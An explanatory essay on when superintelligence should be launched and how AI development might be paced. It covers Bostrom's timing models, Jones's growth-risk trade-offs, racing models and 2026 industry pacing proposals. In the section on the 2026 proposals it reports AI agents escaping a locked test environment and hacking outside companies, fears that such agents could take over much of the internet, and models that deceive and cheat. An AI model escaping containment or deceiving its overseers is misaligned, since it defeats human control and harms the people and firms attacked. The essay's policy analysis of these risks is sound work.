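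Impatience can again favor an earlier launch when life afterward is much better than life today. If it is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait in this example from 7.7 years to 5.7. If it is no better, the same change lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5.

People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom uses a standard estimate from health economics that makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. In the example where life becomes twice as good, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The estimate implies only mild caution, since someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately in return for doubling their remaining life if they survived. Anyone who would refuse that bet should wait longer than Bostrom calculates.

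### Who gains from hurrying

Using an average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict of interest between people with few years left and people with many. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula, without discounting or quality of life, implies that a person with ten years left should want a launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%. A person with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%.

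People who are poor, ill or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and Bostrom argues that adopting such a view would make the best launch date earlier. He notes that people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their relative youth may not favour waiting.

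Bostrom considers the idea that a life is complete at about seventy, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This would lower the value of a successful launch and give more weight to people who have not yet had their seventy years. He rejects the idea because he thinks old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which the treatment is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

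### Fast to capability, then a short pause

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects progress in reducing it to be uneven, because researchers cannot study a system before it exists. Once it does, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. The table shows one of his schedules, starting from a risk of 50%.

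| Stage | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 10 years | 5% | 30% |
| First study of the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 21% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 16% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 12% |
| Fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

Assuming a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good after the launch, and mild caution, developers on this schedule should pause for 1.3 years once they have the system and launch it when the fast progress ends. The pause removes nearly half the remaining risk, a reduction that would take almost 13 years at the earlier rate.

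If developers could also shorten the first stage, then by Bostrom's calculation they should skip all ten years of it and keep the 1.3-year pause. The launch would come ten years sooner, at a risk of 26% instead of 16%. A typical person has a 22% chance of dying in those ten years anyway, so waiting for the safer launch would not be in their interest. On the impersonal view, the ten-point reduction in risk would far outweigh the ten-year delay.

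Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice partly reverses the order of the two-stage strategy, because humanity would hurry towards one of the most dangerous steps to become safe. But both approaches recommend stopping to check before doing anything irreversible.

The advice also differs from Gan's result, which favoured pausing early. In Gan's scenario, the latest model is already running during a late pause and grows more dangerous. Bostrom's main version assumes that developers can hold the finished system back without making the world more dangerous. But Bostrom thinks AI just short of that level might help people start wars or make biological weapons. If the yearly death rate doubled at that point, the best pause in this example would still be 1.3 years. But if research removed 10% of the risk each year instead of 5%, both before the system exists and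 in the later period of slower progress, the same doubling would cut the best pause from one year to under four months.

A medical breakthrough, by contrast, would justify a longer pause. If one reduced death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, and the discount rate were 1.5%, the best pause would be 6.3 years. One LessWrong commenter objects that Bostrom acknowledges how much this would matter but never estimates how likely it is. Others suggest freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that almost nobody signs up for freezing.

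### Letting tests set the date

In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the seven possible risks average 40%. A rational observer should lower that estimate to 24% if the system passes and raise it to 64% if it fails.

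A fixed launch date no longer makes sense. Developers should launch soon after a run of passed tests and keep working after failed ones. In one of Bostrom's schedules, this lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. People are better off on average in all eight schedules he examines, although by less than 4%. He assumes the tests are weak, and points out that they are useful only if those in charge will act on the results.

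### Growth against existential risk

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In the first model of the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that it runs and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society should keep running it until

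value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a person, so the left-hand side is now about 6. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

If γ is 1, consumption has to increase 55-fold before the two sides are equal. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If γ is 2, an increase of 57% is enough, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. At 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central value, the total risk is about 8%. If AI posed a risk of 2% a year instead of 1%, the right-hand side would be 5, and society should never switch it on.

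A second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. This limit does not apply to longer lives. Jones explains that death rates and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both determine whether a person is alive. Halving the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, therefore makes a risk of more than one in four acceptable. Bostrom assumes that lives become 35 times longer, which helps explain why he finds much higher risks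 acceptable.

Jones also counts future generations, who would live longer too. When he gives them much more weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI halves death rates. This result supports gambling for the sake of future generations only if society must choose between using AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting for safer AI might be better. A society that cared so much about later generations would have strong reason to wait if it could.

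In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an EA Forum post, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work by adding a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% less risky each year. In the cases Houlden considers, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% or lowers it by around 0.4%, depending on γ, on the discount rate and on how much safer AI becomes. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally.

People alive today still have reason to pay for safety. In a later chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that people would each give up $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of economic output a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. This spending makes AI safer without delaying its benefits, so it appeals to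 advocates of both risk reduction and speed.

### The objections

One LessWrong commenter points to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. By the same arithmetic, if a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable, so is killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter thinks almost everyone would find this horrible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about posterity should consider the original gamble worse, because the surviving 3% would be about 240 million people, who could carry on civilisation.

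Bostrom replies in the discussion that the 97% figure is only about when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He adds that there may be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing a technology to go ahead. People who care about equality might also object to a scheme that gives some 1,400 years and others nothing.

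The commenter answers, persuasively, that the later models have the same structure with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula would still allow a launch at 32% risk. The distinction between killing people and letting them die helps Bostrom less than it seems to, because launching the system is an act that exposes billions of people to the risk. Jones treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, but he too concedes that many people would think extinction worse.

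Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. Instead, a utilitarian planner decides whether and when to operate, using a measure of healthy years that ignores much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answers that analysing the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision, just as it can inform a patient. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from ideal. His answer justifies doing the calculation but not acting on the result, because a patient risks only their own life, while a launch that suits an 80-year-old could kill a 20-year-old who would rather have waited.

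The most common complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. One critic says that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom responds that he chose the person-affecting view to study it, and that it isn't his overall view. He thinks it may deserve a place within a more complicated ethics, and his earlier papers worked out the impersonal view in the same way. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend much more on current services than on preventing distant harms. The critic accepts this but replies that people can care less about future generations and still care a great deal about whether there will be any, since almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if those already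 alive lived happily to the end.

A person-affecting view can still take the future into account to some extent. Many people alive today want humanity to continue, so a view that counts what they want, as well as how long and how well they live, would give extinction some extra weight.

The evidence for a burst of safety progress is weaker than any of these replies suggests. Bostrom gives reasons to expect one, but he chose its size, and nobody has measured how much safer researchers could make a capable system in its first few months. Without the burst, developers would have no safety reason to build a capable system early. Leaving aside risk aversion about long lives, if the risk started at 50% and fell by only 5% a year, the best launch date would be nearly six years away instead of 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 37%, so a smaller burst makes the best plan both slower and more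 dangerous.

### Combining the two views

Someone who gives some weight to both views needs a way to combine them. Another LessWrong commenter reprogrammed Bostrom's second model to test what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Every launch in his table of waits moved back by at least four years, and many moved back by 10 to 20. If people gave up half, every wait was at least 28 years.

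Another method adds the two kinds of value. Bostrom's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives comes to 1.25 million for each person alive today. If each of those lives lasts a century and counts for only a thousandth as much as a present one, the future is still worth 125,000 years of life per person, compared with the 1,400 that each person hopes to gain. The table applies these methods, without discounting, to a launch whose risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The last two rows include a background hazard to humanity of 0.1% a year.

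| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people alive today | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, but they give up 10% of it | 11 years | 6% |
| People alive today, plus future lives at a thousandth of the weight | 28 years | 1.1% |
| Humanity's survival alone | 29 years | 0.9% |

When the values are added together, future people's interests almost completely determine the result, even at a very small weight. A person who finds that unacceptable could instead treat the two views more like parties bargaining in a parliament, as Bostrom suggests for moral uncertainty. The party representing present people might agree to wait 11 years but not 28. Neither method is clearly right, because nobody knows how to compare the stakes under different moral theories. But both give a much longer wait than the eight months that would suit present people alone.

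The disagreement could shrink once humanity is safe. Bostrom says that if people became safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace for AI. Suppose people already lived for 1,400 years on average and a further step would double their quality of life. With no discounting and the same rate of safety progress, the acceptable risk under his formula would be only about 0.3%. At a discount rate of 3%, it would still be 11%, so the case for caution depends on a low discount rate as well as long lives.

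## Holding back when rivals may not

The calculations so far assume that somebody can choose when humanity takes a dangerous step. In practice, several companies and governments could take it, and each decides for itself. Safety is a public good, because a company that makes AI less likely to kill everyone protects the whole world, including its competitors. But that company bears the burden of the delay alone.

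Suppose three companies each contribute two percentage points to a 6% risk of catastrophe. If one of them halves its contribution by working more slowly, everyone's risk falls to 5%, but that company may lose most of its customers. If the customers move to a less careful rival, even the one-point reduction may disappear.

A company or country with a lead has some room to be careful, but only for a while. Gan reports estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped improving its best models, the rival would catch up in about a year and then set the pace of development.

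### How a lead and trust affect safety

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

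Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means that

s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or 1 if Δ is greater than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this to 40%.

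More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the leader usually has a smaller lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 produce an average risk of 42%. With five teams, the risk is 67%, the same as for two teams that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

An agreement to hold back can fail even when everyone wants it to succeed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the standard name for this problem to the AI companies. Imagine two countries that agree to develop AI slowly. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both keep the agreement, 20% if one of them races, and 25% if both do. A country that races alone wins, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. With an enmity of 0.5, the agreement is worth this much to each country:

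| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| It races | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Inspections can solve this. If both countries go back to racing whenever inspectors discover cheating, a 37% chance of discovering it in time is enough to leave the cheater worse off on average. Trust can also solve it, because neither country would want to cheat, even without inspections, if enmity were below about 0.3.

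### The 2026 proposals for pacing AI

Several AI companies began to discuss this problem openly in 2026. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

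A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might advance AI faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi quotes most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to Willison (2026).

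According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. thezvi defends preparing in advance, arguing that companies and governments that wait for an emergency may be unable to coordinate, or may have to do so by much worse means.

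Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
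3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

This was a change of position from January, when he had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei* quotes that passage and objects that predicting whether countries could enforce a slowdown is about as hard as predicting how hard it will be to keep AI under control.

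Two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI was advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the ones that had escaped at OpenAI could take over much of the internet. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

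An EA Forum essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly argues that each generation of AI has to be safe enough before developers build the next, and that making it safe enough takes time even if AI systems do most of the safety research.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, allow tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

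The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build better ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with 14 days and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait may get longer.

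Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total at most 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic could continue its research with older models. The legally required waits that Amodei wants would total at most 12 to 18 months, which could reach the low end of the "year or two" he hopes for.

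The AI Futures Project published four options for the United States in August. The table gives the project's examples and Gan's estimates of how each kind of rule would change the risk of catastrophe from 75%, its level at full speed. Gan adjusts each rule so that it uses up a year of the country's lead, and tests it under ten sets of assumptions about safety research.

| Option | The AI Futures Project's example | Change in risk, in percentage points |
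|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Down 21 to 68, if the freed power goes to safety research instead |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Down 15 to 71 |
| Older models for AI research | Nine months behind the newest | From up 12 to down 36 |
| Limit on risk | 1% per company per month, judged by outside assessors | From up 24 to down 74 |

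Amodei's waiting period works like the third option, which cuts the risk by 36 points at best and raises it under some assumptions. Such a rule slows research most when models are improving fastest. In Gan's scenario, models improve fastest near the end, when delay adds most to state risk. A company could be confident of a benefit only if it used the wait for safety research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour eventually building superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Their proposal is closest to the two-stage strategy in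 its patience, and it requires the most cooperation.

### Whether the leaders should write the rules

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and doubts that the industry should police itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also supports regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

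David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, thinks the companies should simply slow down, and argues that they don't need Washington's permission to do so (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, than on government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability can deter ordinary harms, but it is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

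In October, Sacks objected to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that he expects this to include much smaller companies eventually. His worry is reasonable, because the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that continues, a fixed threshold will be 64 times lower relative to the largest models in three years. A threshold that rises with the computing power used to train the largest models would avoid the problem.

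Amodei responds to Sacks's main point by arguing that a company can do only so much alone. Anthropic adopted outside evaluators and a waiting period without any law, but industry-wide limits need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The state legislators behind three AI safety laws took a similar view in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the companies to work together on it.

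Anthropic's own steps are small, which is consistent with both Amodei's account of competitive pressure and the suspicion that the company doesn't want to give up much. His motives matter less than which companies the rules would restrict. A speed limit on the most capable models mainly slows the leading companies, including Anthropic, while expensive paperwork for everyone mainly hurts small competitors. Independent assessors and a government that sets the limits itself would answer most of Karpf's objection.

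It is uncertain whether Congress will pass any such law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled but may have better prospects when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline set by a rival

A government that slows its own companies has to keep the risk tolerable without losing the lead to a rival. Gan examines whether it can promise both before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, an 18-month period with a 75% risk at full speed.

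The first promise is to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

Without any safety research, the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month just by being in use, 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling means halving it 5.8 times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of productivity, so the whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the central estimate, no policy can keep both promises.

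This limit is too generous, because a company that spent all its computing power on safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore designs a policy called learn-then-replay, which has two stages:

1. For 12 months, the company stops improving its models and devotes all its computing power to safety research.
2. It then develops AI exactly as it would have done at full speed, but a year late, and continues safety research alongside.

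The second stage is possible because computing power quadruples during the first. The company originally needed half its computing power to advance at full speed. A year later, the same work takes 12.5% of the larger total, leaving 87.5% for safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. This minimum is higher than 57% mainly because training the final model is dangerous in itself. That doubles the hazard at the end, so researchers have to halve it once more.

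| Lowest productivity the government must allow for | Can it keep both promises? | Services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the central estimate | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes, with a cheaper version | 4.1% | 8% |

The loss over five years is small because computing power grows so fast that most of the services come late in the period. Over the first two years, customers lose all services under the 13% version. The version with the smaller loss has a learning stage of seven and a half months and leaves customers 39% of the computing power during the second stage, but they still lose about half the services of the first two years.

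If those figures are right, a year's lead could reduce the risk from 75% to 8% without anyone having to persuade a rival to slow down. But the result depends on untested judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research would be. Gan's central estimate of that productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that letting outside assessors limit each company's risk would cut the danger from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause and works out how productive the research would have to be to achieve it. If productivity is half the central estimate, a government that insists on the ceiling would need a delay of 25 months, and if it is a quarter, 52 months. In either case, the rival would take the lead long before the delay ended.

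Learning first also works only if the lessons stay useful as models advance. If half of what researchers know becomes useless, safety research must be more productive than the central estimate for the policy to work.

Another weakness is that Gan assumes computing power keeps growing at the same rate whatever the company does. Companies buy computing power with money from customers and investors, and a company with no customers for two and a half years might not be able to keep up. Gan also assumes that the company obeys and that the rival's position can be treated as a fixed deadline. In the racing model, by contrast, a rival that saw the leader pause might cut back on safety to try to overtake it.

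The ceiling alone provides less protection than it seems to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, which is more than the risk at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. Even the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month for each of three companies would permit a total risk of 59% over 30 months. A limit on cumulative risk would protect people more directly, though the deadline would make it just as hard to keep.

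### How a pause can fail

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most involve bad timing, evasion, military development, a sudden jump afterwards, or a ban that never ends.

A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when it would help. Warnings that governments ignore can have the same effect if no catastrophe follows. Hasty rules may also produce paperwork that adds costs without reducing the danger. Amodei argues that the time for pacing has now come because researchers have models worth studying. Gan's figures suggest that pausing somewhat early is only slightly less effective than pausing at the best time. Even if safety research triples in productivity over the 18-month period and half the early lessons are lost, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk to 30%, compared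 with 27% for a pause at the best time. But the period starts with AI that automates software engineering, so the figures don't support having paused in 2023. They also don't account for Bostrom's concern that public patience may run out.

Developers may evade a pause by moving to another country or working in secret, which would leave the technology to less careful people. Countries might cheat on a treaty or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Supporters of pacing propose inspections to address these risks. Gan cites research suggesting that governments could detect large-scale AI computing and distinguish training a model from running one, although it is harder to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to check these activities from inside a company. In the example of the two countries, inspections were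 enough even though they would catch cheating less than half the time, so they don't have to be perfect, but they do have to cover both sides. Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of inspections.

A pause that exempts national security could also shift AI development to armed forces, with more interest in destructive uses, less openness and possibly less competent safety research. Campaigning for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the competition. A global ban like Yudkowsky and Soares's would avoid the shift to the military if it allowed no exemptions, but governments are least likely to admit inspectors to military programmes. Amodei's plan for companies leaves this danger largely unaddressed. He also wants the United States to maintain its limits on exports to China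 while seeking China's cooperation. The limits would protect the lead that makes caution possible, but they may reduce the trust that an agreement needs.

Even if everyone obeys a pause on training stronger models, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends if chips and algorithms have kept improving. People would then have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, ordinary computers might become powerful enough to run dangerous AI, which nobody could then control. Yudkowsky and Soares would prevent much of this by banning research on algorithms as well. A slowdown of the kind Amodei favours leaves fewer unused improvements because development continues. Under learn-then-replay, another solution, the company returns to its original pace and uses its extra computing power for safety. A pause therefore needs rules for what happens afterwards, though a rival that never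 accepted them could still rush ahead.

A short pause may turn into a permanent ban, so that humanity never gets the benefits of superintelligence. The authorities enforcing it could become oppressive, and a long recession could make people more hostile to one another. Expiry dates, which MacAskill and Assadi suggest for treaties, would help. But a government could renew a treaty out of habit, and companies that knew the date might prepare to start racing that day.

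How much of this danger is acceptable depends on how risky AI would be without the treaty. By Bostrom's definition, never reaching technological maturity would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk from AI from 25% to 5%. It would improve humanity's prospects as long as its chance of becoming permanent were below 21%. If it cut the risk only from 10% to 2%, the limit would be about 8%. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe therefore has good reason to insist on a pause with a reliable end. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster can accept a treaty without one.

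## How slowly to proceed once safe

If rivals do hold back and the dangerous period ends, humanity will have much more time than it had before. Ord and MacAskill would use it for the long reflection, working out what is worth aiming for before anyone makes a choice that binds all future generations.

### How long it would last and what people would do

The EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* lists several proposed lengths for the long reflection. The table adds MacAskill's earlier figure of 10,000 years and shows what share of the reachable galaxies would be lost over each period at Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year. The third row comes from a research agenda by the philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

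| Proposed length | Who proposed it | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Centuries (or more)" | Ord, 2020 | 1 in 17 million after 300 years |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill, January 2018 | 1 in 500,000 |
| "Perhaps tens of thousands of years" | Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | 1 in 100,000 after 50,000 years |
| "Thousands or millions of years" | Dai, 2019 | 0.1% after 5 million years |
| Perhaps a million years | MacAskill, September 2018 | 0.02% |

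The longer figures are based on how much time humanity could spare. Nobody has estimated how long the questions would take to answer. MacAskill compares humanity to a person who should think for at least a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up the same share of it as 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career.

In 2018 interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is valuable. They would not commit in advance to any moral theory or method. They would pursue only improvements that are good on nearly every view, such as higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world and more empathy. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps create new experiences that bear on moral questions. People would make the judgements themselves,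 or hand them over to AI gradually over a very long time.

MacAskill's later book *What We Owe the Future* adds social conditions. The world would contain many cultures, none powerful enough to conquer the rest. People could move fairly freely between them, so migration would give some evidence of which societies are better to live in.

Ord doesn't want the long reflection to have a formal structure, because he fears that an official procedure might get stuck. He sees it as continuing the messy process that has improved human morality over thousands of years, through politics and religion as well as philosophy. He explained this in the discussion of Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), which he largely agrees with. The post lists eight human flaws that would remain even with AI's help, including being bad at philosophy, not realising it, and being easy to manipulate. Dai thinks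 "reflection" is the wrong word because it implies that people only need more time. Ord would ideally allow thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound.

### What would wait and what could go ahead

Ord would delay radical steps until people can be sure that the risk is low or have found a safer version. His examples are superintelligent AI and spreading humanity throughout the galaxy. *The Precipice* also mentions genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt very different biological forms. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, likewise describes supporters as wanting to put off both the redesign of human beings and substantial space settlement.

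Creating vast numbers of new minds is another natural candidate for delay, because moral theories disagree sharply about it. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a blog post that defends a version of the idea, contrasts a theory that adds up everyone's well-being with one that counts only how far each life is above or below some threshold. Suppose a civilisation could create ten trillion minds, each with a well-being of 1, and the threshold is 2. Creating them would have a value of plus ten trillion under the first theory and minus ten trillion under the second.

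Most other things could continue. MacAskill hopes that humanity will have dealt with poverty and other urgent problems on the way to safety. Ord wants people to keep developing narrower tools that help them think, such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. He would also let them adopt new technologies one at a time, as they judge each worthwhile.

Life-extending medicine is a hard case for the long reflection. A commenter on the EA Forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks it unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding, for the next few millennia, anything that lets people live past 120. If the reflection postponed such medicine, people living through it could lose most of what Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans would give them. If it didn't, they would give up much less, since few of them would have travelled to another star anyway.

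### Why waiting keeps better choices available

The main argument for waiting is that humanity may be wrong about what it wants. MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that if people had settled other worlds a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people today might take factory farming. For the same reason, Bostrom wants humanity to reach a position from which wiser people can choose. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value, and *Option value, an introductory guide* presents it as a way to account for irreversibility in cost-benefit analysis.

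Suppose humanity is 60% confident in an irreversible plan for settling the galaxy. The plan is worth 100 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, in which case a rival plan would have been worth 100. Waiting reduces whatever humanity eventually achieves by 1%, but gives people time to learn which plan is better.

| What humanity does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Starts the plan now | 60 |
| Waits, and then chooses correctly 61% of the time | 60.4 |
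| Waits, and then chooses correctly 80% of the time | 79.2 |
| Waits, and then always chooses correctly | 99 |

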